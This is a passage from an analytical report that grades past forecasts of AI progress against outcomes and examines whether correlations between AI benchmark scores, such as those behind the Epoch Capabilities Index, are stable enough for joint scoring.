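| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents | 1 year | 5 benchmarks, revenue, public concern | 77.5% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome | Mixed for benchmarks, too low for revenue, too high for concern |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | 1 year | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 14% forecast, at least 33% scored | Too low |
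| January 2026 | Ajeya Cotra | 1 year | 10 tasks | Tasks fell 30–50% faster than expected by August | Too low so far |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | 8 months | METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours forecast, 3 hours reached in April | Unsettled |

### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers estimated how many years it would take for various tasks to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible for AI. The tasks included folding laundry, writing a top-40 song and winning at the video game Angry Birds. Rethink Priorities researcher Levermore (2023) checked 32 of the tasks six and a half years later. He judged that AI had achieved ten, while the median forecasts implied about nine.

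He gives the experts a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. He rounded each task's probability down to the nearest one for which the experts had given a date, so a task with a 10 percent chance within 3 years and a 50 percent chance within 10 counts as 10 percent.

The experts were about right on how many tasks AI would achieve, but their judgments about which tasks it would achieve barely improved their score. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28 percent chance, roughly the experts' average, would have scored 0.22 (a new calculation). The experts also score 0.22 if we interpolate linearly between the dates instead of rounding down.

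Levermore reads the evidence more favourably. When he randomly reassigned the forecasts to different tasks, the score rose to 0.31, where higher is worse. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But the 0.31 came from a single random reassignment, and the average over all possible reassignments is 0.27. Beating even that average would show little skill, since shuffled forecasts do worse than giving every task the same probability.

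He also tested the experts' overall pace by scaling all their predicted times. Making them 1.2 or 1.5 times as long raised the score to 0.25 or 0.27, and shortening them by the same factors gave 0.24 or 0.29. But his rounding exaggerates how much a delay worsens the score. For 13 tasks, the 10 percent date was exactly five years away, just inside his 5.5-year window, so a small delay turned a 10 percent forecast into zero. With linear interpolation instead of rounding, the five scores from slowest to fastest are 0.23, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.25. These scores are too similar to show whether the experts were 20 percent too fast or too slow.

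Some of the outcomes are also debatable. In the survey, a task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to try. Levermore counted only public achievements, and allowed an extra year for them. His 90 percent interval for the number of tasks achieved is 7 to 15. Changing one verdict from "not achieved" to "achieved" adds 0.025 to the score if the experts' probability was 10 percent, and nothing if it was 50 percent. He counted high marks on a high school essay as not achieved, three months after the release of ChatGPT. Changing that verdict alone would give a score of 0.24.

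The wording of the questions also affected the forecasts. Respondents asked for a date gave AI a 50 percent chance of producing a top-40 song within ten years, while those asked for the probability within ten years gave 27.5 percent.

The experts gave AI at least a 50% chance of winning at StarCraft and Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry, but Levermore counted none of these as achieved. They gave much lower odds to writing good Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions, all of which he counted as achieved. Some of the overestimates may reflect a lack of effort by laboratories, which had little reason to work on Angry Birds once language models became successful.

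By 2026, 28 of the 32 tasks had reached the date by which the experts gave AI an even chance of doing them, so repeating the exercise now would be a much better test.

### Different errors for different indicators

The Metaculus tournament shows a similar split. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023. These questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

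The analysis checked for bias by finding the percentile at which each outcome fell in Metaculus's forecast distribution for that question. If forecasts are calibrated, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles, and for all questions combined they did not differ significantly from this pattern. But benchmark results tended to fall high in the distributions, while computing and paper counts tended to fall low. These opposite errors cancelled out in the combined results, as they do in growth forecasts over the business cycle. Economic outcomes were slightly low, but this could be due to chance.

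The forecasts were not very accurate. Metaculus uses a version of the log score in which higher is better and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30 percent of the forecasts scored below zero. When forecasts were too high, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. Accuracy did not clearly depend on the forecast horizon or the number of forecasters.

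According to the analysis, these indicators may not all measure AI progress. One of the computing questions was based on a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

Earlier studies of Metaculus had different results. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. A separate tournament in late 2019 and early 2020, with leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, showed no bias across the 34 questions that had resolved. A change in the mix of questions could make Metaculus appear to have gone from expecting too much progress to expecting too little, even if forecasters were just as biased on each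 type of question as before. Suppose that outcomes are always one standard deviation above the forecast on benchmark questions and one below on all others. The average error is then −0.4 standard deviations if 30 percent of the questions are about benchmarks, and +0.4 if 70 percent are.

### The surprises in mathematics

Many of the largest underestimates since 2021 concern mathematics. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks from Hypermind, a site that pays successful forecasters. The forecasters expected the top score on one of them, MATH, to rise from about 7 percent to 13 percent by June 2022. Minerva set a record of 50 percent, a gain about seven times as large as they had expected.

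The forecasters' other errors were much smaller. Their forecasts were about 10 points too low on MMLU, 2 points too low on a video recognition test, and 4 points too high on a test that uses images altered to fool the model.

The XPT's participants then underestimated progress on MATH again, and most did not expect an olympiad gold so soon. Forecasts about mathematical research were even less accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had reportedly solved hundreds of other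 open problems.

The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, this implies about 6 percent in the first year. Todd forecast a 7 percent chance by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

These forecasts aren't independent evidence of a general bias, even though they come from different panels. Steinhardt's survey and the XPT both included the MATH benchmark, and the later questions concern closely related skills. A panel could have badly misjudged progress in mathematics while being about right on the rest of AI.

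### Early results from LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published an accuracy report on LEAP by December 2026, but a few questions already give some indication of the forecasts' accuracy. In November and December 2025, the institute asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent shortly after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

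A reader replied that the result rested on only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14 percent of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about 5 percent of the time (a new calculation), and the chance that at least one model does so is higher when several are tested. Luck is therefore a possible but unlikely explanation for GPT-5.2's result. Todd reports a best score of 53 percent by the end of 2025, which would be very hard to explain by luck.

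The other early result concerns METR's 80 percent time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what it would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, compared with 1.5 hours when the institute wrote the question. According to Todd, a model had already reached 3 hours in April, so the final value can't be below the public's forecast, and modest further progress would be enough to put it above the other two.

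The panel's longer-range forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The experts expected the increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours within about eight months and the increase from 3.4 to 8 hours to take at least three years, although each is slightly more than one doubling. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, and the public in 2037.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

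In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and that company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. He thought a listener who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

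He started with his own forecasts. In a March 2025 article, he described what would happen by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. He now judges that about three of those informal predictions are on track and three or four were too slow. He also made five formal forecasts for LEAP after joining the panel in August 2025, and compared them with other participants' answers.

| Indicator | Todd | Others | Outcome so far |
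|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | Mostly lower | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | Lower on average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | About 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Interval included 5.7% | About 4% | 5.7% |
| AI revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $90 billion | $100 billion in July 2026 |

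(The superforecasters' $90 billion covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, as does the outcome. Todd's figure covers frontier AI companies in general.)

Five questions from one forecaster's record are weak evidence for ranking whole groups. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions in late 2025, and that experts usually expected more progress when they disagreed. A few months later, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts on METR's time horizon. The XPT is stronger evidence for Todd's ordering, but its forecasts are from 2022 and cover only a few AI outcomes.

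Company leaders' forecasts are even harder to assess, because leaders have not answered a common set of questions and an evaluator must choose which remarks to count. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. It had settled five by September 2026, and only the prediction of an olympiad gold came true. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Someone who read only this list would think leaders were wildly optimistic.

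The scoring rule also affects the result. The ledger counts a prediction as a miss if the event hasn't happened by the deadline, whether it happens three months late or never. Under Todd's rule, a prediction that comes true three months late is close to a success.

Lists of predictions can reveal overconfidence about AI but almost never an underestimate, because they leave out advances that nobody predicted. The annual State of AI Report (2026), for example, grades its own yes-or-no predictions. Of 59 from 2018 to 2024, it counts 31 as hits, 8 as partly right and 20 as misses. Most of them say that some unusual event will happen within a year, so a miss usually means that the event didn't happen.

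Todd also includes the AI 2027 scenario. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, estimated that quantitative progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75 percent. But the scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion.

He agrees that forecasters did well on some broader effects, since most expected little impact on GDP and employment by now. That result would affect the overall verdict more if he had given economic questions as much space as benchmarks and revenue.

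### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are useful because she published her tasks and probabilities in advance. In January she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80 percent chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of doing each harder one. She reviewed the forecasts in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

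| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: achieved | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice: not achieved |
| Logistics | Organize a child's party: unclear | Organize a wedding: far from achieved |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not achieved |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel: probably achieved | Make a much better text game: not achieved |
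| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: achieved | Write a paper for a top journal: ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the tasks 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, while logistics and video were roughly on track.

That conclusion is uncertain because it depends on whether the mathematics paper counts. Her probabilities imply that AI would achieve five tasks by the end of the year, four of the easier ones and one of the harder ones. When she wrote the review, about 60 percent of the forecast period had passed and three easier tasks looked achieved. If the paper also counts, the total is four of the expected five, or 80 percent, which puts AI about a third ahead of schedule, assuming that achievements are spread evenly over the year. Without the paper, the total is 60 percent, which is on schedule.

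The prediction about the paper was hard to grade. AI systems had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the systems couldn't yet explain such work well enough to write the paper themselves. She decided that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit", because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics. She also used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help grade the tasks. In Fable's assessment, AI had probably organized a party somewhere without anyone documenting it, but Cotra accepted Sol's more cautious assessment.

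She notes that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make tasks easier for AI. In January, several people whose views she respected told her that her forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish.

By March, her forecast for METR's 50 percent horizon at the end of 2026 already seemed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that when she made the forecast, the best model could do tasks of about five hours. At the long-run rate of slightly under two doublings a year, the horizon would reach just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She thought recent progress might have been faster, so she set her median at 24 hours and her 20th percentile at around 15. Her forecasts for 2025 had been too high on most benchmarks, so her errors on capabilities changed direction within about a year.

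### Why reviews find underestimates first

Todd's and Cotra's reviews both appeared before the end of the year they were judging, which makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A record can only rise, so an evaluator may know in August that a forecast for December was too low, but can't yet know that a forecast was too high. Suppose a panel's medians for 20 records are well calibrated, and ten records will end the year above them and ten below. If four records have already passed their medians by August, all four known errors are underestimates.

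The same applies to questions without a fixed year. The LEAP question about a Millennium Prize problem can be answered "yes" long before 2040, but it can't be answered "no" until the deadline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had outcomes at the time of its report. The olympiad question was among them because AI won gold so early.

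Early resolution can't explain the whole pattern. Steinhardt's forecasters and the XPT's participants predicted MATH scores for fixed dates, so a low score would have been just as visible as a high one. The same is true of AI Digest's 2025 survey. The problem mainly affects the evidence from 2026, and it should shrink once all the forecasts for that year have resolved.

The choice of benchmarks is a more persistent problem. Survey organizers prefer tests with room for improvement, and laboratories concentrate on tests that seem hard but achievable, so scores can rise quickly. Todd thinks he misjudged progress when scores are still low. He had treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent as comparable to one from 10 to 12, when it was closer to one from 10 to 20. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, the previous best score was one problem in 15, or about 7 percent. The experts forecast 14 percent, about one doubling,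 but the score reached 33 percent, more than two doublings.

### One bias or several

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in some areas and overestimated it in others. The 2016 experts were about right on how many tasks AI would be able to do, but wrong in both directions on individual tasks. Metaculus forecasts were too low on benchmarks but too high on computing and publications. AI Digest's respondents were close on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

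A change over time fits somewhat better, since forecasts from before 2021 show no clear overall bias and most capability forecasts since then have been too low. Todd says nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends. That caution was sensible, but it led to one-sided errors. It can't be the only cause of the low forecasts, because Steinhardt's forecasters badly underestimated future progress on the MATH benchmark in 2021, well before progress sped up.

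Differences between panels may affect forecasts as much as the date of the survey. AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's participants both forecast performance on FrontierMath. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest's respondents gave a median forecast of 40 percent for the end of that year, which was almost exactly right. Todd's forecast of 32 percent for the end of 2026 was higher than most on LEAP, even though LEAP's panel had more recent information and was forecasting for a date one year later. If LEAP's survey had come first, with the same answers, someone could have mistaken the difference for forecasters learning from experience. The two groups probably also differed in how closely they followed AI.

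Forecasters did not consistently overestimate AI's social effects, so dividing their errors into capabilities and social effects is also too simple. AI Digest's panel overestimated public concern but underestimated revenue by nearly half. LEAP's participants underestimated how many work tasks AI would help with. Revenue and use at work both depend on what customers can do with the models, while opinion polls also depend on what else is worrying people. Forecasts on Metaculus's economic questions, which mostly predate the boom in AI revenue, leaned slightly toward overestimation.

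In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares AI 2027 and extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the tasks AI completes in real research work are much shorter than those forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade. His argument is a good reason not to treat errors in forecasting benchmark results as errors in forecasting AI's usefulness. However, he tests the fastest forecasts, so his argument does not show that the median expert expected too much.

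Since about 2021, most panels have expected too little progress on tests with clear right answers, especially in mathematics. This is the best-supported underestimate, and it is fairly narrow. Revenue forecasts also appear to have been too low, but that evidence covers only a few years. As with the pooled indicators in the previous tests, many of these errors come from the same few years and the same advances in AI, so there are far fewer independent surprises than questions.

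Forecasters could also overcorrect by assuming that the pace of AI development has doubled when it has not. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports on a METR study from November 2026, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

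## Whether the correlations between AI indicators are stable

Raising the assumed correlation between benchmarks from 0 to 0.6 in the joint score for AI Digest's 2025 survey cut the panel's advantage over a forecast of no change from more than tenfold to 2.4-fold. The value of 0.6 was a guess, and although researchers have published many correlations between AI benchmarks, most of them measure a different quantity from the one the joint score needs.

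### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

Most published figures are correlations across models, which measure whether AI models that score high on one benchmark also score high on another. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation is nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects as between benchmarks in the same subject (0.68 and 0.79, although Epoch's text is inconsistent about which is which).

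Correlations between changes compare years instead of models. They are positive if the record for mathematics tends to rise most in the same years as the record for programming. Correlations between forecast errors also compare years, but they use the difference between each outcome and what a panel expected.

A joint score requires the correlation between forecast errors. The closest substitute is the correlation between changes in the indicators. The two are equal if a panel forecasts the same gain every year, because its errors then differ from the actual gains only by a constant. For other panels they can differ. Suppose general progress causes 60 percent of the variance in each benchmark's yearly gains and benchmark-specific causes account for the rest, so the gains have a correlation of 0.6. If forecasters can predict half of the general variance and nothing else, their errors have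 a correlation of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4) = 0.43. If they can instead predict half of the specific variance, perhaps because they know which benchmarks companies are working on, the correlation is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

Any two benchmarks that include models from both 2019 and 2026 will look closely correlated across models, because the newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch warns about this effect. Its data on METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, which pushes correlations up, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024. Forecasters already know that newer models are better, so correlations across models don't measure how forecast errors are related. Those errors depend on how much better next year's models turn out to be, and at which tasks.

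Comparing records over time doesn't solve the problem if the evaluator correlates their levels rather than their yearly gains. Suppose two records each rise by an average of 10 points a year for ten years, and their yearly gains vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. Their levels will have a correlation of about 0.99, even though a large gain in one doesn't predict a large gain in the other. Anything else that rose steadily over the decade, such as the price of a stamp, would correlate with both nearly as strongly.

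### How the ECI turns many scores into one

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each model's general capability as a single number that accounts for most of its benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with this equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The researchers chose the values of C, D and α that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs two arbitrary fixed points. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

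Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses the same equation but estimates a range of plausible values for each capability. It also allows scores to vary more near 50 percent than near 0 or 100. Neither version uses release dates, so the index rises over time only because the scores do.

Even if a single capability drives all the benchmark scores, the correlations between them may not be stable, because the benchmarks have different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so a few years later WeirdML scores could still be rising when ARC-AGI scores had almost stopped.

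The ECI's fit to benchmark scores is better evidence for a single capability than its existence, because the index assumes one. Its equation explains an average of 81 percent of the variance in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent for those with more than 25. But the data include very weak and very strong models, which makes a good fit easier to get.

### How much one factor explains

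Researchers usually test for a common factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance. Factor analysis is similar but separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance unique to each one.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks (the same model can appear at several levels of reasoning effort). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses the same company's scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 19 models on five benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though 77 percent of the possible scores are missing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark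 Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind the ECI, limited to benchmarks created since 2023.

| Study | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Krakauer | First component: 90% |
| Zhu | First component: 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | One factor: 75% |
| Epoch AI | First component: about 50% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | First two factors: over 90% |

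If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. By this approximation, Zhu's 79 percent for 12 benchmarks implies an average correlation of 0.78, close to the 0.79 Zhu reports for rank correlations. Epoch's figure implies about 0.5.

The correlations also depend on the choice of tests. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models tasks adapted from human cognitive testing, and the first component explained only 39 percent of the variance. Strong common factors may therefore partly reflect which benchmarks the industry prefers.

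These are all correlations across models. Removing the effect of release dates brings them closer to the correlations needed for a joint score. Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed the deviations. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.71. In a similar adjustment by Zhu, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the 95 percent interval for the fall ran from −5 to 33 percentage points. The common factor is clearly more than a shared time trend, but how much more is uncertain.

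Krakauer also looked for changes over time, using four older benchmarks. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among seven from the following six months, and 64 percent among four released since September 2024. He concludes that models are becoming more specialized while still sharing a general capability. The last figure is very weak evidence, because by a rough calculation made for this report, the first component would explain about 60 percent of the variance even if four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks. When he added models one at a time instead of splitting them into periods, the share stayed above 90 percent, but that method keeps the old, weak models that inflate correlations.

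### What one factor leaves out

The second component in Epoch's analysis was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of using computers and software, including OSWorld, and negative weights to the hardest tier of FrontierMath and to tests of video understanding and visual physics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch called it "Claudiness".

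Zhu also found a sign that a single factor misses some of the structure. Standard criteria supported only one factor, but three factors predicted a model's scores on held-out economic benchmarks better than a simple average of its other scores did, explaining 81 percent of the variance compared with 77 percent. This was true for linear prediction methods, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse.

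The Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive to the remaining four percentage points. When every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation ρ, the distance divides the unevenness of the errors by 1 − ρ. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases that part of the distance by an eighth, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 increases it by half. A common factor can therefore summarize models very well and still leave a joint score poorly determined.

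Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method estimates hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, which is accurate enough to decide whether a test is worth running. But the AI Digest panel's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was off by only 7 points, and much of an error that size could come from the part of the score that common factors don't explain.

### Saturation

Correlations between benchmark scores can't stay stable even if a single common factor determines every score, because benchmarks have a maximum. Suppose that one ability determines the scores on two benchmarks and rises by one unit each round, from −1 to 5. Both scores follow the ECI's equation with a slope of 1, but the easier benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and the harder one has a difficulty of 3.

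| Ability | Easier benchmark | Change | Harder benchmark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | | 1.8% | |
| 0 | 50.0% | +23.1 | 4.7% | +2.9 |
| 1 | 73.1% | +23.1 | 11.9% | +7.2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | +15.0 | 26.9% | +15.0 |
| 3 | 95.3% | +7.2 | 50.0% | +23.1 |
| 4 | 98.2% | +2.9 | 73.1% | +23.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | +1.1 | 88.1% | +15.0 |

The scores have a correlation of +0.83, but the changes in scores have a correlation of −0.83. Scores on the easier benchmark rise fastest when scores on the harder one have barely begun to rise, and their growth slows just as growth on the harder one speeds up. An evaluator who looked only at the changes might conclude that progress on one skill hinders progress on the other.

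The same mistake about ability also produces different benchmark errors in different rounds. Suppose forecasters expect ability to rise by one unit and it rises by two. If it started at −1, they underestimate the easier benchmark by 23 points and the harder one by 7. If it started at 3, they underestimate them by 1 and 15 points respectively. The later errors would look highly unusual under a covariance matrix estimated from the early rounds, even though the forecasters underestimated the rise in ability by the same amount.

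Converting the scores to log-odds solves the problem in this example. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which here equal ability minus difficulty, so both benchmarks' log-odds rise by 1 every round. If ability rose by uneven amounts, they would still rise by the same amount as each other in each round, and the correlation between their changes would be 1.

The scale also affects real forecasts. These are the 2025 panel's errors on the four benchmarks with percentage scores, in points and in log-odds (new calculations):

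| Benchmark | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| Cybench | +20.0 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | +0.7 | +0.03 |

The forecast error on SWE-bench Verified is little more than half the error on OSWorld in percentage points, but the two are almost equal in log-odds. This is because the SWE-bench Verified forecast was 88 percent, in a range where each further point is harder to gain.

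Log-odds become unreliable near the ends of the scale. Many benchmarks contain faulty questions, so even a perfect model would score below 100 percent. In Krakauer's fitted curves, scores level off at 94 percent on MMLU and at 92 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. If the true maximum is 95 percent, a rise from 93 to 94 percent is a step of 0.70 in log-odds measured against that maximum, but 0.16 measured against 100 percent.

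Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. For example, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose by 30 points in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). An annual survey may therefore record only two or three useful changes on a benchmark before having to replace it.

### When the measurement changes

A benchmark can also change while its name stays the same, as OSWorld does whenever its designers update its tasks. Its record for 2025 also depends on the source, because Stanford HAI still gives 66.3 percent, a figure Epoch has since corrected to 72.6 percent. With a median forecast of 60 percent, the error would be 6.3 points using Stanford HAI's figure and 12.6 points using Epoch's.

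For RE-Bench, Epoch AI notes that the 2025 outcome covers only five of the seven tasks. The seven tasks' maximum scores range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. Depending on which two tasks are missing, the highest possible average could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03 (a new calculation), so the outcome of 1.13 isn't quite the quantity that respondents forecast.

In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Forecasts of the record score made in late 2025 were about the original version, but scores reported after June may be from the corrected one. Some of the apparent progress since those forecasts could therefore come from better answer keys.

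The panel may have overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified less than its error suggests, because flawed tests may have held scores down. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark, saying that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of its tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4 percent of those, or about 82 problems (16 percent of the benchmark). If none of them could be solved, the maximum score would be about 84 percent, below the panel's forecast of 88. However, the models Epoch tested had together solved 87 percent of the problems, so at least some of the flawed ones are solvable. Before the audit, Epoch had put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent and doubted that flawed questions explained why scores stopped near 80.

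Invalid benchmark questions are probably much less common than Stanford HAI's figures suggest. The figures range from 2 percent for the MMLU mathematics questions to 42 percent for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Stanford HAI's chart labels them "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that experts confirmed as invalid.

In March 2026 METR corrected its time horizon calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. If METR can only report "at least 16 hours", an evaluator will know that her forecast was at most 8 hours too high, but not whether it was too high or too low. And if the reported value stays at the limit while other indicators keep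 rising, its changes will no longer correlate with theirs.

Revisions that affect only one indicator usually weaken the measured correlation. Suppose the true yearly changes on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 10 points. If measurement differences add an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 6 points to each change, the correlation falls to 80/136 = 0.59. This much noise is realistic, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that running the same benchmark with different testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points.

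The ECI combines many benchmarks, but it doesn't avoid these problems, because the set of benchmarks also changes. The original paper used 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the data together, so new results can slightly change a model's ECI value even when its own benchmark scores stay the same.

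Some correlations arise from how the indicators are constructed. Epoch finds a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and its component benchmarks, partly because each benchmark helps determine the index. A survey that asks about both the ECI and its component benchmarks will count some of the same progress twice. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that their scaling makes them rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can reveal a sudden jump in one field but not a lasting difference in its rate of progress, so a correlation between them over time would mostly reflect the scaling.

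### Training aimed at particular skills

AI companies can also change the correlations on purpose. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different skills.

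Epoch describes two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, and companies can only raise scores on them together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay to improve each ability. Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. It considers companies' heavy spending on specialized training data possibly stronger evidence.

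Both explanations predict strong correlations in past data, but only the deep explanation gives a reason to expect them to last. If the contingent explanation is right, a company could weaken a correlation that had held for years by moving its training budget from mathematics to office work. Forecasters might anticipate such a shift, and it would then affect the correlation between changes in the indicators more than the correlation between forecast errors.

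Surveys usually ask for the best score by any model, and the best scores in two subjects may depend on different companies' release schedules. If one company holds the record in coding and another in mathematics, a delay at the first would hold back only the coding record, even if every individual model were equally good at both subjects.

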